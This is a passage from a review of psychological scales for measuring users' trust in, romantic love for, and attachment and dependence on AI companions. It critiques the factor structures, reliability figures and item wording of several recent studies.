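Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce the Human-AI Trust Scale, the most thorough of the new instruments, in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They started with 63 items from older questionnaires and nine from their own interviews and focus groups. They surveyed 1,546 adults in China and the United States to identify the factors and another 1,426 to confirm them. The final scale has 22 items in four factors, and the four-factor model fit the data well (CFI of 0.956, RMSEA of 0.055).

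| Factor | Sample item | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | "AI is my close friend" | 0.94 |
| Competence trust | "I can trust the information presented to me by AI" | 0.86 |
| Benevolence and integrity | Being able to "talk freely to AI", sure that it "would want to listen" | 0.81 |
| Perceived risk | "The AI is deceptive" | 0.89 |

The scale separates three of the four meanings of trust. Its competence factor covers accuracy, its benevolence and integrity factor covers confiding, and its affective factor covers being cared for, through the item "My needs and desires are very important to AI". These three factors correlate at 0.59 to 0.66, noticeably less than the two factors of Shang and colleagues. But none of the 22 items measures whether people would act on what the AI tells them, which is central to the sociological definition.

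The factors' names are less reliable than the factors themselves. The item about talking freely falls under benevolence and integrity here, although McAllister counted a nearly identical item as affect-based trust. The item about needs and desires comes from a standard measure of benevolence but is grouped here under affective trust. Two papers reporting "affective trust" may therefore be measuring different things, so comparing them requires looking at the items.

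Several of the affective items measure something other than trust. "I feel that the AI is a part of me" measures the same thing as the overlapping circles, and "I like using AI for chatting to relax" measures enjoyment. A person could agree with both and never tell the AI anything important. For companion users, a high score on this factor might be better described as closeness.

Sun and colleagues then grouped users with similar answers. More than half (53.7%) scored high on all three kinds of trust and low on risk. About 6% trusted the AI's competence but felt little affective trust. Another 3.7%, about 53 people, scored high on every kind of trust but also on risk. No group combined high affective trust with low competence trust, a pattern one might expect in someone who loves a companion that often gets facts wrong. That pattern may be rare in general or only among general users of AI.

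None of these questionnaires appears to have been validated on people with an established AI companion. The Human-AI Trust Scale comes closest, because its respondents at least described AI that they used. Shang and colleagues relied on written scenarios and mock chats, and the other questionnaires are mainly reworded versions of existing ones. They may all still work for companion users, but a good alpha in another population is weak evidence that they do.

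### What competence and warmth change

In the 2026 experiment *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi and colleagues varied a chatbot's behaviour and measured trust and closeness separately. They had 115 people, with an average age of about 21, chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding someone's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings) in the same way. Each person had 18 exchanges with the chatbot and rated it after every second one.

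The table shows how much ratings rose on a seven-point scale between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Quality varied | Trust | Closeness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | 0.41 | No clear effect |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did, while warmth had more effect on closeness. This is the best evidence so far that trusting a chatbot and feeling close to it are different, because one measure changed a lot when the other changed only a little. It also suggests that people who answered the single question "To what extent do you trust this AI?" were mostly judging whether it knew what it was talking about.

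Most of the effect of competence (1.97 of the 2.31 points) came from the step between minimal and medium. People distrust a chatbot that can't answer their questions. The step from medium to maximal added only 0.34, and more warmth at that end made no detectable difference. Popular companions are presumably all competent enough to hold a conversation, so competence may explain much less of the variation in trust among their users.

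The result for cognitive empathy is also hard to interpret, because the instruction to show more of it raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. The instruction may have increased trust mainly because it made the answers better.

The order is reversed for written text. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), trust ratings correlated more strongly with sociability (0.79) than with competence (0.67). Psychologists often treat trustworthiness as part of warmth, as did the instructions in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps people first consider intentions when deciding whether to trust another person, but first consider whether a machine works when deciding whether to trust it.

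Companionable behaviour by a chatbot may not increase users' trust in it. In a multi-country sample in *CompanionSim* (2026), such behaviour lowered both affective trust (coefficient −0.03) and cognitive trust (−0.04). These effects are tiny and tended to be larger among people who used AI less often, so they may not apply to regular companion users. But they are evidence against assuming that if a chatbot behaves like a friend, people will trust it like one.

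Researchers also disagree about the order in which trust and attachment develop. McAllister thought that people need some evidence of reliability before an emotional bond can produce trust. Lan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, propose that with AI, attachment can come before trust. They found that the two were linked among 538 Chinese students, but a single survey can't show which came first.

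### Following advice and telling secrets

Questionnaires are only one way to measure trust. In *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) describe one tradition that treats trust as a state of mind, which researchers ask about, and another that treats it as a choice, such as cooperating in a game, which researchers can observe.

For accuracy, the usual behavioural measure is how far people move towards advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the AI's estimate and then gives a final answer:

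weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the AI's. Someone who first guesses that a repair will cost £400, hears £600 from the AI and settles on £550 has a weight of 150 / 200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. To measure confiding, researchers can count what people disclose and rate how sensitive it is.

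Following a chatbot's advice and disclosing personal information to it are both imperfect measures of trust. People may follow advice because they have no idea what to do themselves, and they may tell a chatbot about an illness because they haven't thought about where the chat is stored. Someone who has had a dull week will disclose little, even to a companion they trust completely. Heavy reliance can also be a sign of dependence rather than well-founded trust.

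There is little evidence on how well people's reported trust matches their behaviour. McAllister found that managers' reports of checking up on a colleague were almost the exact reverse of their cognition-based trust. A model that merged the two measures fitted no worse, so McAllister dropped the questions about checking. But the same managers answered both sets of questions, and the study did not observe their behaviour. The experiments on reliance and disclosure measured only what people intended to do. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between trust and how often people said they used AI, but people can use something often without trusting it. No published study appears to have tested whether companion users' trust scores predict which advice they follow or what they confide.

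### The character, the model and the company

Even a clear question about secrets may not specify who the user is trusting to keep them. A user might trust Luna, the character they talk to, because she has never mocked them, but trust the underlying model less after an update changes how she answers. They might not trust the company, which stores the chats and decides who can read them. Kadambi and colleagues point out that someone who tells an AI friend personal things is really sharing them with whoever operates it.

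One item on the Human-AI Trust Scale is about whether people could confide in AI and know that it "would not discuss my concerns with others". A user could reasonably agree because an AI companion can't talk to their neighbours, or disagree because the company's employees might read the chat. Sun and colleagues interpret the factor that includes this item as trust in institutions, but none of its items mentions the company that runs the AI. They also suggest that people who score high on both trust and risk may welcome an AI's emotional support while distrusting its commercial motives. That is plausible, but the answers can't confirm it because the risk items refer only to "the AI".

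Researchers could easily write separate questions about whether Luna would ever use a secret against the user and whether the company would ever let anyone else see it. Some people would probably have no opinion about the company, which would be worth knowing.

### What an average hides

Suppose Anna has talked to her AI companion every night since her divorce. She tells it everything and feels that it cares about her, but she has caught it inventing facts and always checks its advice before acting on it. Tom uses a chatbot to plan his investments and does what it recommends. He would never tell it anything private, and he thinks it's silly to believe that it cares about him. Both rate four statements from 1 to 7.

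| Statement | Anna | Tom | Anna after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answers are accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| I would act on its advice without checking | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| I can tell it my secrets | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| It cares about me | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

On average, Anna and Tom have the same moderate trust in AI, but they face different dangers. A leak of stored chats could ruin Anna's life and would barely embarrass Tom. He could lose his savings if the AI made a confident mistake about shares.

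The average can also stay the same when Anna's own relationship changes. In the last column, an update has made her companion more accurate but colder. She now believes more of what it says but tells it much less, and her trust score is still 4.25.

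## Romance and love

A user can trust an AI companion and feel close to it without being in love with it. Most researchers who have tried to measure love for AI start from the triangular theory, which the psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed in 1986. In this theory, love has three components. *Intimacy* is a feeling of closeness and connection. *Passion* is physical attraction, sexual feeling and excitement. *Commitment* is the decision to love someone and to keep loving them. Intimacy is much the same as the closeness that the overlapping circles measure, so passion is the main difference between a lover and a close friend.

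In Sternberg's theory, intimacy, passion and commitment can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. He called intimacy and passion without commitment "romantic love", and intimacy and commitment without passion "companionate love". The article *Use of the term "romantic love"* describes the theory as hugely influential and says its measurement holds up well across cultures, but identifies little research that confirms the combinations.

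Critics have long objected that passion, intimacy and commitment correlate too highly to be separate components of love. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat this objection in *Measuring Love Toward AI*, and their own data have the same problem. Among 205 Chinese adults asked about a real or imagined AI lover, passion correlated with intimacy at 0.81, and commitment correlated with each of the other two at 0.77. If scores are roughly normal and "high" means above average, about 68% of people would be high on all three components or low on all three, compared with 25% if the components were unrelated.

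The three components also had nearly the same correlations with other measures, at 0.63 to 0.67 with trust in AI and −0.62 each with a playful, uncommitted attitude to the relationship. They may still be distinct, because all three may be high in a happy relationship. But researchers who only ask people how much they love their companion will rarely be able to distinguish them.

### Changing one component at a time

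An experiment is a better test because it can show whether something changes passion without changing intimacy. In *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance* (Niu, She and colleagues, 2026), 134 people aged 17 to 24 watched four characters of the opposite sex introduce themselves in 30-second videos. Three characters were AI-generated (a 2D anime character, a 3D cartoon and a highly realistic human), and the fourth was a real student. Participants then rated each character on three items for each component of love and three for trust. One passion item was "I find his/her figure and appearance very attractive", and one commitment item asked whether they would be willing to legally marry the character.

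| Character | Intimacy, women | Passion, women | Intimacy, men | Passion, men | Commitment, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D anime | 4.32 | 3.37 | 4.13 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| 3D cartoon | 3.38 | 3.09 | 3.94 | 4.04 | 3.31 |
| Realistic AI human | 3.86 | 3.23 | 3.99 | 5.35 | 3.47 |
| Real human | 3.41 | 3.00 | 4.11 | 3.91 | 3.95 |

Men felt much more passion for the realistic AI woman than for the real woman, but about the same intimacy. Women felt more intimacy with the anime man than with the real man, with no clear difference in passion. Participants trusted the real people more than the AI characters, and felt more commitment to them than to two of the three AI characters. So people can separate these feelings when they have a reason to, and the correlations among intimacy, passion and commitment (0.56 to 0.65) were lower than those Li and colleagues found.

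The experiment provides little evidence about why the ratings differed. It used only one character of each style for each sex, each with its own voice and field of study, so the men may just have found one particular woman pretty. It is also unclear whether the commitment items measured commitment. Men gave the real woman an average of 4.55 out of 7 for commitment after watching her for half a minute, which looks more like a rating of her general appeal.

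The four-factor model also fits less well than reported. Niu and colleagues give an RMSEA of 0.065 for 134 people, but their chi-square of 157.97 with 48 degrees of freedom implies 0.131 for a sample of that size. The published figure matches a sample of 536, which is four ratings from each of the 134 people. The analysis therefore seems to have treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people.

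### Love for ChatGPT and companion apps

Researchers applied the triangular theory to machines before the current companion apps became popular. The literature review *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* describes a survey about intelligent assistants in which Song and colleagues linked intimacy and passion to commitment, and commitment to the intention to use the assistant. In *Will users fall in love with ChatGPT?*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2025) surveyed 466 people who had interacted emotionally with ChatGPT. Users who thought it was emotionally intelligent and good company scored higher on the components of love, and these scores were associated with emotional dependence.

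A survey like this can't really answer the question in its title. A correlation between love and dependence means only that people who score higher on one tend to score higher on the other, and that could be true even if nobody in the sample was in love.

The same caution applies to *I love you, my AI companion! Do you?* (Ng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 527 people who had used a companion app in the past three months. The survey was not limited to users with a romantic partner, and its screening question oddly listed Reddit as a companion app alongside Replika and Character.AI. Passion was the best predictor of emotional attachment to the companion (standardised coefficient of 0.51, against 0.22 for intimacy and 0.12 for commitment). Together the three explained 63% of the variation in attachment.

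Ng and colleagues define "passion" in two ways, and only the first is about desire. They first define it as physical attraction, sexual feelings and excitement. When they explain their predictions, they use a definition from research on activities, in which passion is a strong inclination towards something people like, find important and spend time on. By that definition, a keen gardener has a passion for gardening. They also note that other researchers have applied the triangular theory of love to musical instruments, brands and e-wallets, so a love score does not by itself show that the feeling is romantic.

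In a related criticism, Li and colleagues say that Song's team and Chen, Jing and colleagues borrowed scales of brand love, which marketing researchers developed to measure customers' attachment to products. In their view, such scales leave out commitment and mostly reflect how good a product seems, so the "love" would fade if the product got worse. The point about commitment doesn't quite fit, because Song and colleagues included it. The point about quality is stronger, since someone who says they love ChatGPT may mean it the way people love their phones.

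Other studies took scales of human love and replaced "partner" with "AI". Li and colleagues found that this produced items about visiting each other's homes, which make no sense for a chatbot.

*Bonding with AI* (Xu, 2025) used chats rather than a questionnaire to measure how much intimacy, passion and commitment 8,631 users expressed to AI companions over three months. All three rose as people chatted more, but at a slowing rate. Users also expressed more love to companions in roles such as romantic partner than in roles such as service provider. Analyzing chats avoids asking people to sum up their feelings, but a user who writes "I'll love you forever" may be role-playing.

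### Six styles of love

Li and colleagues wanted a scale designed for AI from the start, and they based it on a different theory. In 1973 the sociologist John Alan Lee compared love to a colour wheel, with three primary styles (Eros, Ludus and Storge) that mix to form three others (Mania, Pragma and Agape). His theory mainly describes the way people love rather than how strongly they love. Clyde and Susan Hendrick used it to develop the Love Attitudes Scale for human relationships in 1986.

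Li and colleagues wrote 51 new items for the Love Attitudes Scale toward AI, and four psychology experts reviewed them. The researchers gave the items to 383 Chinese adults and kept the best four for each love style, 24 items in all. They tested the scale's structure on another 311 people, then gave a third sample of 205 the scale along with measures of love, trust and dependence. The table shows the average scores in the third sample and the correlations with three of the other measures.

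| Style | Lee's meaning | Sample item | Mean (1 to 7) | Passion | Trust in AI | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eros | Passionate | "My AI lover's appearance perfectly matches my aesthetic" | 5.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Storge | Based on friendship | "I enjoy spending quiet time with my AI lover" | 5.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Ludus | Playful | "A relationship with my AI lover does not require a long-term commitment" | 3.07 | −0.62 | −0.46 | −0.33 |
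| Mania | Obsessive | "I have a strong possessiveness towards my AI lover" | 4.79 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Pragma | Practical | "I highly value the problem-solving ability of my AI lover" | 5.44 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Agape | Selfless | "For my AI lover, I am willing to endure anything" | 3.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Eros, supposedly the passionate style, correlated with passion at only 0.28, while friendship-based love correlated with it at 0.76. This is because Li and colleagues redefined Eros after pilot studies as wanting an attractive AI lover, and removed passion and excitement from it. All four Eros items are about looks or other external attractions, such as the voice. Yet Li and colleagues still describe high scorers as passionate. A user could score low despite adoring a companion that exists only as text, or score high by caring about the avatar's face while feeling nothing for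 the companion.

Mania also became narrower. The human scale has an item about being unable to concentrate on anything else, but the four items kept here are all about jealousy and possessiveness, mostly over the AI's other users. Someone who stays up all night with a companion but doesn't mind sharing it would get a low score. Pragma now covers how useful the AI is instead of a partner's family and education. One of its items mentions housework, which a chatbot can't do.

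The third sample provides some good evidence that love for AI differs from heavy practical use. Passion, intimacy and commitment correlated with emotional dependence at 0.43 to 0.53, but with functional dependence, which Li and colleagues call instrumental, at no more than 0.10. If the love questions only measured enthusiasm for AI, they should have correlated with both kinds of dependence.

### Why six factors

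The six-factor model fitted the second sample well (CFI = 0.957, RMSEA = 0.050, SRMR = 0.049), and better than many scales for AI companions fit their data. However, Li and colleagues had fixed the number of factors at six when they analyzed the first sample, because Lee's theory has six styles, so that analysis could not have produced a different number.

They checked that six factors had eigenvalues above 1, meaning that each accounted for more variation than a single item would. But they seem to have done this after choosing the items, because one of their preliminary tests has 276 degrees of freedom, the number of pairs among 24 items (51 items would have 1,275). They had kept those 24 because each was closely related to one of the six factors and much less to the others, so it isn't surprising that six factors appeared.

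The good fit in the second sample is evidence that the chosen items belong in these six groups, but much weaker evidence that people have six ways of loving an AI. Li and colleagues had dropped more than half of the original items, and they report no comparison with a model with fewer factors.

Most of the second sample had also never had an AI lover, and 199 of the 311 people answered about an imagined relationship. The scale for human relationships allows this too, but nearly everyone has watched human couples all their lives, whereas someone imagining an AI lover may be thinking of a film. These 199 people's answers show what they expect such a relationship to be like. Those expectations are worth studying, but they are not perceptions of an existing bond.

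Mixing the two groups can also distort the factors. People with experience of an AI lover scored higher on Storge and Agape, and people without it scored higher on Ludus. Storge and Ludus would therefore correlate negatively in the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each group. Testing the model on experienced users alone would solve this, but there were only 112 of them, fewer than five per item.

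People who were imagining a relationship with an AI also expected to be slightly more jealous than people with an AI lover said they were. Li and colleagues conclude that having an AI lover goes with a more mature style of love, but people who think of such a relationship as a game may never start one.

Across the three samples, 341 of 899 people (38%) said they were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that such relationships are spreading to the wider population. But the participants were paid volunteers on an online survey platform, and in the Elon survey only 9% of American AI companion users had recently used AI for romantic chat. The two studies covered different countries and asked different questions, but 38% is still far too high to assume that it applies to the public.

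### The test that Storge failed

Storge failed a common test of discriminant validity based on the **average variance extracted** (AVE), which is the average of the squared loadings of a factor's items. Storge's four items had loadings between 0.55 and 0.70, and its AVE was 0.421. Storge therefore accounted for an average of 42.1% of the variation in its items, and the rest came from random error or from things specific to each item.

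The Fornell–Larcker test requires a factor's AVE to exceed its squared correlation with every other factor. Storge failed because its AVE was 0.421 and its highest squared correlation was 0.508, which implies a correlation of about 0.71. It therefore had more in common with another factor than with its own items. The other factor was probably Agape or Ludus, because those correlated most strongly with Storge in the third sample (0.52 and −0.50).

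Storge seems to fail this test more because its items are weak than because it is too similar to another scale. The correlation of 0.71 is lower than the 0.77 between the two factors of Banks's companionship scale. If all four Storge items had loaded at 0.72, AVE would have been 0.518 and Storge would have passed with the same correlation. The items cover trusting the AI as a confidant, feeling at ease, spending quiet time together and sharing daily life, which are different enough that one would not expect them to correlate very closely.

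Storge passed a more lenient test, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), which divides the average correlation between items of two different scales by the average correlation between items of the same scale. The ratio roughly estimates how closely the two scales would correlate without measurement error. It was below the usual limit of 0.85 for every pair of styles.

Li and colleagues blame the failed test on a ceiling effect. Storge had the highest average of any style in the second sample (5.52 out of 7) and the smallest spread, and when nearly everyone agrees with an item, its correlations with other items tend to be lower. This explanation is plausible, but it still leaves the scale worst at distinguishing between users on companionship, which is probably the main thing they want from an AI lover.

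### What romantic users talk about

Interviews can show what a questionnaire has left out. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. The participants came largely from online communities, so the study can't show how common any experience is. However, several themes came up that neither the triangular theory nor the love styles cover.

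Some users felt shame about the relationship. One man said the worst part was that he couldn't tell anyone, because people would think he was crazy. Another user had artist friends who strongly oppose AI, and lied to them about using it. A love score will not measure this shame, since a person can be both deeply in love and deeply ashamed. Shame may also lower the score, since people who hide a relationship from their friends might play it down in a survey.

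Many also valued not having to make small talk, wait for a reply or comfort anybody else. One man admitted that he rarely asked his companion how she felt. Others were relieved that they no longer burdened their friends. One woman said of talking to her companion, "I don't have to feel like I bothered anybody." Scales of human love barely measure this lack of demands, because human partners always have needs of their own. The lack of demands also makes Agape scores hard to interpret. A low score might mean that a user isn't devoted, or only that the companion has never needed a sacrifice.

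Commitment is also hard to measure. Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companion, and five of those had gone back. Lost chats, memory failures and software updates caused some of the trouble. One woman wondered after each update whether her companion was "still himself" or another model that had inherited his memories. It is unclear how she should answer a question about staying with him forever. She also said that being apart from him felt "like taking drugs", which suggests that people sometimes return because they can't bear to stay away. A commitment item would not distinguish that from a free decision to stay.

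A few people described relationships that a normal questionnaire wouldn't capture. Four spoke as if the relationship might continue outside the digital world, and one man imagined waking up in his companion's arms after his death. Others described effects on their human relationships. A woman with a boyfriend had become less interested in talking to him. Another thought she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, because she had already experienced an ideal relationship with her AI. Outcomes like these could help test whether a love score predicts anything important.

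### Asking for a label or a score

The simplest way to measure romance is to ask users whether their companion is a romantic partner. This respects the user's own view of the relationship, and the result is easy to report, but small changes in wording can change what is counted. For example, Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Someone could do that for amusement without thinking of the chatbot as a partner.

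A graded score can capture differences among people who choose the same label. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users in China, 35 of whom described their AI as a romantic partner and 17 as a friend. They then built a questionnaire from the interviews and gave it to 673 people. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not fix the number of factors in advance. The interviews had suggested six themes, but the questionnaire answers supported only four factors: emotional realism (feeling that the bond is real), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

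The five items for romantic intimacy cover warm feelings towards the AI, enjoying intimate interactions, sharing moments such as proposals, starting sexual conversations and fantasising about the AI in real life. They had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77. Romantic intimacy correlated with the other three factors at 0.47 to 0.58, and correcting for measurement error raises these correlations to 0.60 to 0.76. Merging all four factors into one made the fit much worse (CFI of 0.827 instead of 0.919). Romance therefore seems partly distinct from confiding in an AI or fearing its loss, even though the three components of Sternberg's theory are hard to separate from each other.

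Translation could blur the distinction, however. In English, one item reads that thinking about the AI makes the user feel "all warm and cozy", which could describe a friendship. The Chinese original uses *tianmi* ("sweet"), a word people often use about couples.

The survey also asked participants whether they saw AI as a tool, assistant, confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member. When Chen, Xue and colleagues compared scores, they combined participants who chose friend, romantic partner or family member into one group. This group scored higher on romantic intimacy than people who called AI a confidant, who in turn scored higher than people who called it a tool or assistant. The results don't show whether people who chose "romantic partner" scored higher than people who chose "friend", which is the comparison that would best test a romance scale.

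The label a user gives an AI could easily conflict with their score on a romance scale. A user who acts out proposals and sex scenes as interactive fiction might agree with most of the romantic items and still call the AI a toy. Another might call it her husband but never have a sexual conversation with it. Labels are also slow to change. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman downgraded her companion from partner to friend before leaving it, and a graded score might have shown earlier that her feelings were fading.

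No particular score marks the point where a friend becomes a partner, so researchers who want a cut-off would have to find it by comparing scores with labels. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) measures satisfaction with items adapted from a questionnaire for couples, but satisfaction doesn't show whether a bond is romantic, because people can be satisfied with a friendship or unhappy in love. It would be better to ask for the label first, let people choose more than one or write their own, and then give the romantic items to everyone, including those who say the AI is only a friend.

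## Attachment and dependence

Attachment and dependence concern how much a user needs an AI companion. Someone can love a companion and still get along fine without it for a month. Attachment means turning to a particular partner for comfort and security, and is a normal part of close relationships. Emotional dependence means relying on a companion to manage one's feelings to the point of impaired control or harm. Questionnaires often fail to distinguish the two, because both attached and dependent users will say they would hate to lose their companion.

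Attachment theory began with the work of John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth on infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adult love and grief. It identifies an attachment figure by what people use that figure for:

- *Proximity seeking*: they like to be near the figure.
- *Safe haven*: they go to the figure for comfort when they are upset.
- *Secure base*: they feel able to explore and take risks because they can come back.
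- *Separation distress*: they protest or grieve when they are apart.

A toddler shows all four attachment behaviors when she plays near her father, runs to him when she falls, climbs the slide again once he has comforted her, and cries when he leaves. These behaviors don't require the attachment figure to feel anything in return, and *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines attachment to AI as a one-way emotional bond.

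### Comfort or advice

In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) first tested whether people use AI in these ways at all. They gave 56 Chinese adults who had used AI a short questionnaire called WHOTO ("who to turn to"), with two questions on each of the first three functions.

| Function | Is AI among those you... | Yes |
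|---|---|---|
| Proximity seeking | most like to spend time with? | 23% |
| Proximity seeking | don't like to be away from? | 45% |
| Safe haven | want to be with when upset or down? | 20% |
| Safe haven | would count on for advice? | 75% |
| Secure base | would want to tell first about an achievement? | 16% |
| Secure base | can always count on? | 39% |

Yang and Oshio counted a function as present if someone said yes to either of two questions. For the safe haven function, one question was about advice and the other was about wanting AI's company when upset. They report that 77% of people used AI as a safe haven, which is 43 of the 56 people. Of these, 42 had said yes to the question about advice, so only one qualified solely by wanting AI's company when upset. Someone who only asked ChatGPT for practical advice, such as how to word a resignation letter, could therefore be counted as using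 it as a safe haven.

The paper also reports that 75% of pilot participants used AI as a secure base, which doesn't match its table. Nine people said yes to one of the two secure-base questions and 22 to the other, so at most 31 people, or 55%, could have said yes to either. The pilot is decent evidence that people rely on AI for advice, but only about a fifth of this small group turned to it for comfort.

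### Anxiety and avoidance

Psychologists usually describe differences in how adults attach to others with two scores, attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. People high in attachment anxiety worry about being abandoned and want a lot of reassurance. People high in attachment avoidance dislike closeness and keep their distance. People low in both are securely attached.

Yang and Oshio's Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) measures anxiety and avoidance towards AI. They took most of their 20 candidate items from questionnaires about partners and pets, tested them on 63 people and kept seven. Four measure anxiety, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection". Three measure avoidance, such as "I prefer not to show AI how I feel deep down". After the factor analysis, they dropped an item about worrying that one might become dependent on AI.

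In the main study, 242 people answered the seven items. The two-factor model fitted very well (CFI of 0.992, RMSEA of 0.028). Cronbach's alpha was 0.69 for anxiety and 0.79 for avoidance, and both scores correlated at 0.69 with the same people's scores a month later. These values are reasonable for such short scales. The average anxiety score was only 2.26 out of 7, so most people disagreed with those items.

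A more basic problem is that the scale measures the style of an attachment without establishing that one exists. A person who thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine could agree with "I prefer not to be too close to AI" and score as avoidant. Someone who disagreed with all seven items because the idea seemed silly would get the same score as a securely attached user. The items also refer to AI in general, although people normally become attached to someone in particular.

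Anxiety towards AI correlated only weakly with anxiety towards other people (0.17), and avoidance towards AI did not correlate with avoidance towards people. So users don't seem to simply carry their usual attachment style over to AI. Yang and Oshio had also expected anxious users to use AI more often, but found no link (−0.03). They may have missed one because the highest answer to their frequency question was seven times a week, which many companion users would exceed in a day.

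EHARS has no items about separation or abandonment. Yang and Oshio argue that fear of abandonment hardly applies, because an AI is always available and cannot choose to leave. But the company that runs the AI can close it down, so a user's worry about being left can be realistic. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 users of the companion app Soulmate after it shut down. Users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

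### Two scales called the AI Attachment Scale

Cheng and Yu (2026) measured the strength of attachment more directly with their 15-item AI Attachment Scale. They found three factors in the answers of 531 people, which they named Emotional Support, Separation Distress and Secure Base, and confirmed this structure with another 375 people. Emotional Support resembles the safe haven of attachment theory, and proximity seeking has no factor of its own. Cheng and Yu treat anxiety and avoidance as separate from attachment itself. People with more attachment anxiety were more attached to AI (a standardised coefficient of 0.44), and people with more avoidance were less attached (−0.53).

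Researchers who use this scale should report the three scores separately. In attachment theory, a good secure base makes it easier to be away from the attachment figure. A user who goes to a party because her companion encouraged her is using it as a secure base, while a user who leaves the party early because she misses her companion is showing separation distress. Both users could have the same average across all 15 items.

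Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025) had already published another AI Attachment Scale in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, also with 15 items and three factors. They developed it in five studies with 1,259 people from Singapore and the United States. Its factors are emotional closeness, social substitution (using AI in place of people) and normative regard, so it has no factor for separation or a secure base. People who scored high on it tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but they also reported more positive feelings and more satisfaction with life. A score reported for "the AI Attachment Scale" could therefore come from either of two scales that measure rather different things.

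### Items from addiction research

Scales that measure dependence on AI draw on three sources: addiction questionnaires, questionnaires about depending on another person, and newly written items. Many combine these sources.

The addiction questionnaires mostly follow Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction, which Agarwal and colleagues looked for in Reddit posts. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. They include a six-item scale of problematic use of conversational AI, adapted from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, and the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which follows psychiatric criteria for addiction.

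The components are easy to turn into items, but with a companion most of them have an innocent explanation too.

| Component | What a user might report | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Thinking about the companion for much of the day | People newly in love do this |
| Mood modification | Talking to it to feel better | Comfort is one purpose of companionship |
| Tolerance | Needing longer chats to get the same comfort | The user may have more on their mind than before |
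| Withdrawal | Feeling restless when the app is down | The user may miss the companion |
| Conflict | Losing sleep, work or friends over it | Friends may object to AI, however little the user chats |
| Relapse | Deleting the app and then reinstalling it | People also go back to partners they miss |

Scores for conflict and relapse are probably the most informative, since they can show that use is doing harm or that the user has tried to stop and failed. A high total score based mainly on salience and mood modification could describe a happy relationship.

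Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from research on social media, smartphones and computers. One study took seven items from a questionnaire about fast-food addiction.

### Items about depending on a person

Other researchers adapt scales of emotional dependence between people by replacing the person with AI. In *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted five items from a scale of affective dependence and a scale about rapport with robots, and gave them to 1,622 pupils at Chinese junior high schools. A single-factor model fitted the responses well, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.948.

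That alpha is too high to be reassuring. With five items, it implies an average correlation of 0.785 between them, so the items may be little more than five versions of the same question.

There may be another reason for it. The standard deviation of the total scores was 6.24, slightly more than the 6.06 expected if every total from 5 to 25 were equally common. A spread that wide usually means many people scored near one end or the other. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much the pupils used AI, and some of the lowest scorers may hardly have used it. A pupil who never talks to chatbots would presumably reject all five statements. Mixing such pupils with enthusiastic users raises the correlations between items, but those higher correlations don't show that the scale can distinguish a mildly dependent user from a severely dependent one.

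Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adapted the craving items of an interpersonal dependence scale for another 1,589 Chinese adolescents. Five experts reviewed the wording, and adolescents tried out the items before the survey. The reported alpha of 0.946 conflicts with the average variance extracted of 0.62, which implies an alpha of at most about 0.89, though that would still be high.

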